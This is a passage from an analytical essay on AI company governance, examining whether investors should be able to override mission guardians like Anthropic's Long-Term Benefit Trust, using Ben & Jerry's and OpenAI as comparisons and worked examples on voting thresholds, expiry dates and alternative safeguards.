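Court delays also matter more for an AI company than for Ben & Jerry's. The former directors of Ben & Jerry's sued in November 2024, and 21 months later the court had ruled mainly on who was allowed to sue. A statement about Gaza loses much of its purpose in that time, but the company can still make other statements. If an AI company releases the weights of a dangerous model, people can copy them within hours, and no later ruling can retrieve the copies.

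## Should owners be able to override a mission guardian?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) compare Unilever, OpenAI and Anthropic, and prefer Anthropic's design because a supermajority of its investors can end the Trust. Anthropic announced this failsafe in 2023, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Unilever had no agreed way to end Ben & Jerry's independent board, and OpenAI's stockholders cannot end the Foundation's rights without its consent.

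### An argument from three companies

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward managers for raising profits, because profits are easy to measure, but nobody can write a similar contract to reward a guardian for benefiting humanity. If the guardian also chooses its own successors, nobody outside can replace it for doing the job badly. They call such guardians "agents without principals".

Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little and give way to investors, partners and founders whenever the company needs money. Fried and Reiter accept this, but think guardians may also do too much. They use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the risk that guardians hurt investors and set back their own mission at the same time. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop sales in the West Bank, but the Israeli licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell there. OpenAI's directors dismissed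 Altman, but he came back and most of them left. Some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later quit to start possible competitors.

Foundations and trusts control other companies without such trouble. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company. But Hershey's profits pay for a school and Novo Nordisk's pay for medical research and other good causes, so both guardians have much the same interests as other investors. The clothing company Patagonia has a purpose trust but no outside investors who might object. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined outside investors with a guardian whose mission could seriously reduce profits. Anthropic was the only one of the three with an override and the only one that did not go through a public crisis.

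This comparison is the weakest step in the argument, because Anthropic differs from the other two companies in many ways. Fried and Reiter mention its youth, its leaders, the trustees' duty to consider investors, and the trustees' absence from the company's board. They write "We don't know why" Anthropic has avoided a crisis, yet they are confident that the override makes a crisis much less likely. Three cases cannot support that confidence, so it has to come from their reasoning about incentives.

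An override also might not have helped in the two crises. Unilever, as the sole owner of Ben & Jerry's, could have used one at any time, and OpenAI's staff acted faster than a stockholder vote could have. Fried and Reiter could answer that the threat of removal would have stopped both boards from acting. But a threat works only on people who foresee the opposition, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about Altman.

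Guardians can also have reasons to hold back even when owners can't override them. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the events of 2023 soon, because competitors have caught up and engineers could take abandoned projects elsewhere. They worry more about the long run. Fried told Gioino that people who design a company's governance should "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as its current leaders.

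*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws almost the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the structure left the social mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. Later events support this reading, since none of the independent directors remained after Magnum changed the board's rules. In a footnote, Fried and Reiter reply that the former directors are challenging the change, and that for more than four years everyone involved had treated the board as unaccountable. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

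### Mistakes that owners have a reason to correct

Trustees can misjudge a risk, or come under the influence of a chief executive, a government or a political cause. If they choose their own successors, a bad group can stay in control for a long time. Fried and Reiter think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, whose articles described its social mission as "nonpartisan" and whose listed priorities were matters such as sustainability and charity. An override lets someone outside the group end its control.

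Stockholders have a reason to correct only some of a guardian's mistakes. They may vote to remove trustees who block a safe model, because the decision loses them money. But they will probably keep trustees who have been won over by a chief executive and approve every model, since profits may rise. Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes a guardian more likely to do too little. To correct a passive guardian, a company needs someone with a different interest, like the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's Foundation.

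Passivity may well be the more common fault. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards profit, even though both limit their shareholders' power, because of pressure from "superstakeholders" such as employees with a large claim on future profits. OpenAI's staff exerted strong pressure of this kind in 2023. Competition adds to the pressure. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 report that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one. There was no public sign that stockholders had threatened to use the override. An override would increase the pressure already on a guardian to give way.

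Another argument for an override is that investors will not fund a company without one. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose a guardian whom investors cannot remove. Gioino reported that Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI to found companies, and that neither company adopted a guardian. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 although its investors had no override, and buyers of Anthropic's public shares accepted that the founders could outvote them. Investors evidently accept limited control when they want a stake badly enough. They may have paid less than they would have with an override, and a less popular start-up might not be able to raise the money without one.

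OpenAI's listing will be a better test. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

Owners who can lawfully override the guardian also have less reason to look for a way around it, which is what Unilever and Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's.

### Why an override should be hard to use

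If a simple majority of stockholders could end a guardian's powers, they would probably keep the guardian only while it did little to hurt their interests. People who joined the company because of its mission would then be relying on the stockholders' goodwill, as they would at any other company. A guardian is most useful when the owners would prefer not to have one, so its powers have to be hard to remove at that point.

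Stockholders have more reason to override a mission guardian as the business grows. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, 45% more than in the quarter before. A delay that cost the company a tenth of its quarterly revenue would have cost about $1.2 billion in the second quarter and $1.7 billion in the third. Stockholders would have had a stronger reason to object in the third quarter, even though the model would have been no safer. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for planning to raise the required stockholder vote over time.

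A high threshold helps protect the promise only if some voters still care about it when a lot of money is at stake. If all of them want to be released from it, they can meet any threshold.

### Investors may agree and still be wrong

Fried and Reiter think investors are unlikely to use the override when humanity is actually at risk. They expect investors to override trustees who behave unreasonably, but to worry that using the override at other times could bring public criticism or government intervention. On this view, a very large vote against the trustees is a sign that they have behaved unreasonably.

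The main objection is that investors will also unite to override a sensible decision that costs them money. Suppose a company worth $100 billion wants to release a model that would add $5 billion to its value. The release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that bankrupts the company and does $1 trillion of damage to other people.

| | Average gain | Average loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
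| Investors | $4.95 billion (99% of $5 billion) | $1 billion (1% of $100 billion) | $3.95 billion gain |
| Everyone else | none | $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion) | $10 billion loss |

Investors can lose no more than their shares are worth, so they can profit on average from a release that does more harm than good. If the trustees block it, every investor might honestly think them unreasonable and vote to remove them. Even a unanimous vote would show only that the decision cost investors money. The trustees are there to consider the harm to other people, which does not appear in the investors' accounts.

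Fried and Reiter's argument is more convincing when everyone can see the danger, because few investors would want to be blamed for ignoring it. But a guardian matters most when the evidence is disputed, and investors then have a financial reason to believe the lower estimate of the danger.

A fund that owns 1% of this company might also own shares in thousands of others, so that it would bear 1% of the outside damage. On average, it would gain about $40 million from the release through its stake in the company but lose $100 million elsewhere, so it should support the trustees. Under an 85% threshold, funds like this and sympathetic founders and employees could protect the trustees if together they held just over 15% of the votes.

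Even before the listing, Anthropic's founders might have made the override difficult or even impossible to use if they were willing to give up some profit, according to Fried and Reiter, who put each founder's stake at slightly less than 2% of the company. Fried and Reiter expected a listing to dilute the founders and weaken this obstacle. Instead, the founders received 50.1% of the general vote in November. If the override now depends on that vote, outside investors cannot use it without the founders' agreement, and Fried and Reiter's main reason for preferring Anthropic's design no longer holds.

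### How an unused override changes decisions

An override can matter even if nobody uses it. Fried told Gioino that guardians will back off when investors really dislike their plans, "because they don't want to be thrown out".

Suppose a company has 100 votes and its trustees want to delay a model for nine months. The longer the delay, the more voters would support removing the trustees.

| Length of delay | Votes to remove the trustees | Result at a 75% threshold | Result at an 85% threshold |
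|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | trustees stay | trustees stay |
| 3 months | 60 | trustees stay | trustees stay |
| 6 months | 84 | trustees removed | trustees stay |
| 9 months | 90 | trustees removed | trustees removed |

Without an override, the trustees would choose a nine-month delay. With an 85% threshold, they can delay for up to six months and keep their positions, and with a 75% threshold, only three. Nobody votes in any of these cases, so an outsider might conclude that the override never mattered, although it shortened the delay by three or six months.

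The example also bears on Stein-Perlman's complaint in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Here the trustees impose a six-month delay even though 84% of the voters want to remove them over it. A guardian subject to an override can still have a lot of power if the voting threshold is high.

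In practice, trustees would have to guess how people would vote. If their estimate could be wrong by ten votes, a six-month delay might produce 94 votes against them instead of 84, so cautious trustees would choose a three-month delay even at the 85% threshold. They might also avoid a confrontation by appointing directors whom investors find acceptable, which would be even harder for outsiders to notice.

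Fried and Reiter assume that fear of removal will deter the directors the trustees choose. But Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company and serve one-year terms, so they have less to lose than a chief executive would. If they believed a model could kill thousands of people, they might block it and accept removal, knowing that a vote would take time and draw attention to the danger. The override would then deter them least when they thought the danger was greatest. It would be equally weak against trustees who were completely sure but badly mistaken.

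### The difficulty of collecting the votes

The table assumes that everyone who wants the trustees removed will vote, but someone has to organise the campaign. If removing the trustees would raise the total value of a company's shares by $4 billion and the campaign would cost $20 million, an investor with 2% of the shares would gain $80 million and might pay for the campaign alone, while an investor with 0.1% would gain $4 million and would not.

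Missing votes can also protect the trustees. Suppose the threshold is 85% of all outstanding votes and 90 votes are against a nine-month delay. If the holders of six of those 90 votes do not take part, only 84 remain and the proposal fails. The trustees could then impose the full delay, which they would have avoided if they had expected every holder to vote.

An override is less of a threat to a mission guardian when shares are spread among many small investors. At a private company, a few funds may hold most of the votes and can agree on an override in a few phone calls. An 85% threshold may therefore protect a guardian much better after the company goes public, provided that the new shares carry votes and no single holder controls the result.

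### Founder control and expiry dates

If nobody can override a guardian, the arrangement depends on choosing the right people. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that selecting five trustees for Anthropic was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees who choose their own successors take the same gamble whenever a seat opens.

Even trustees with a simpler task can serve their beneficiaries badly. The Hershey trustees' job is to provide money for one school, but Fried and Reiter cite a 2008 study in which Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that the trust's control of the Hershey company had agency costs. These are the losses that arise when people who manage something for others follow their own preferences. It should be much harder to tell whether trustees are serving humanity well.

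Founders with extra votes are similarly hard to remove, and there is more evidence about them. According to Jay Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg reported, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The strong returns Ritter found for such companies cover only their first three years, which is too short to show what happens when a founder stays in control for decades.

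Because of that later period, some investors want founders' extra votes to have an expiry date, often called a sunset clause. A founder's plans may be essential when a company is young and out of date 20 years later. The founder may also have sold most of their shares by then, and so lose little from a bad decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, among the smallest in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public. For every dollar Anthropic loses, he loses about two cents. Once he has given away 80% of his shares, he will lose less than half a cent. This may make it easier for him to put safety before profit, but it also means he will lose less from any other decision that costs the company money.

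Neither Anthropic's Class F share nor the Trust's Class T share has a fixed expiry date. Class F could last 40 years if three of the founders stayed that long.

At Ben & Jerry's, the effect of a time limit on the board's powers would have depended on its length. The shareholders' agreement that set out those powers was signed in August 2000, so a ten-year limit would have ended them in 2010, long before the public dispute with Unilever. A 20-year limit would have ended them in August 2020, a month after the board voted to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements and nearly a year before the company announced it. Unilever would probably have avoided the crisis, but the board could no longer have defended the parts of the mission that had caused no trouble.

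A good end date for a guardian's powers is even harder to choose at an AI company. The case for limiting founders' control is that founders tend to become less useful as a company matures, but a guardian may become more useful as models become more powerful. A date set ten years in advance could fall in the year the company builds its most dangerous system.

### Alternatives to a single vote

A company can add other conditions to a stockholder vote, or replace the vote with them. Each deals with a different abuse.

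| Condition | Abuse it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | removing trustees only because a decision was expensive | owners may present a quarrel over profit as misconduct |
| Approval by a court or regulator | owners judging their own case | it can be slow, and officials may know little about AI |
| Waiting period | a rushed vote, or one forced by people who have just bought shares | trustees who have stopped functioning stay too |
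| Public notice | a private deal among large holders | it cannot stop a determined majority |
| Two votes, months apart | removal in a short panic | investors may stay angry |
| Expiry unless renewed | bad trustees surviving because nobody organises a vote | opponents need only prevent renewal |

Requiring stated grounds for an override addresses the problem of the $1 trillion accident most directly, because investors would have to show more than a financial loss. The grounds need to be facts that a judge can check, such as a bribe or a board seat left empty for a year. A ground like "acting unreasonably" would restart the original argument, because investors and trustees would disagree about what was reasonable. A similarly vague phrase in the Ben & Jerry's merger agreement, "reasonably acceptable", led to a court dispute.

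Court approval suits misconduct better than technical disagreements, because a judge can decide whether a trustee took a bribe but will find it much harder to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A specialised regulator might be able to handle both, although the company could try to influence it.

A waiting period can delay the vote or limit who may take part in it. If stockholders must wait 90 days between proposing a removal and voting on it, the trustees have time to explain their decision. If stockholders can vote only shares they have held for a year, an activist cannot buy a large stake and vote the trustees out the same month. Neither rule stops long-standing investors who have already decided to remove the trustees. Public notice gives employees, journalists and officials a chance to object, which nobody had when xAI gave up its public purpose.

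If owners had to vote twice, six months apart, to override the guardian, its trustees could delay a model for six months before anyone could remove them. They would have little reason to shorten that delay, but they would still risk removal if they tried to block the model for two years. The guardian could therefore act freely in an emergency but could not keep running the company against almost everyone's wishes. However, a six-month delay could be enough to ruin a company with strong competitors.

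Requiring 85% of the votes to end a guardian's powers protects it, because holders of just over 15% can block the change. But if renewing those powers takes 85%, the same share can end them. A simple majority would be a safer requirement for renewal, but at Anthropic the founders would decide the result alone if the general vote applied. The company could instead hold a vote every five years and keep the guardian unless 85% voted to end its powers. Investors would no longer have to organise a campaign, and the guardian would still be protected against a small group of opponents.

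A single threshold is a poor fit for both a guardian that has stopped working and one that costs investors money, so a company could use a separate rule for each. If the trustees stopped meeting or left seats empty for a year, a simple majority of stockholders could replace them once a court had confirmed the facts. If the trustees were working properly but investors disliked their decisions, removal could require 85% of the votes in each of two ballots, with public notice. The first rule would have to exclude problems that the owners had caused. Otherwise, a company could withhold information and staff from its trustees, wait for them to fail, and then remove them under the easier rule.

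Both of those rules rely on owners to start the process, so neither would guard against trustees who approve everything. Someone who does not profit from the company, such as a regulator or an independent enforcer of the trust, would also need the right to go to court. The court should be able to replace the trustees without ending the guardian's powers. Otherwise, owners who had benefited from a weak guardian would benefit again when it was removed.
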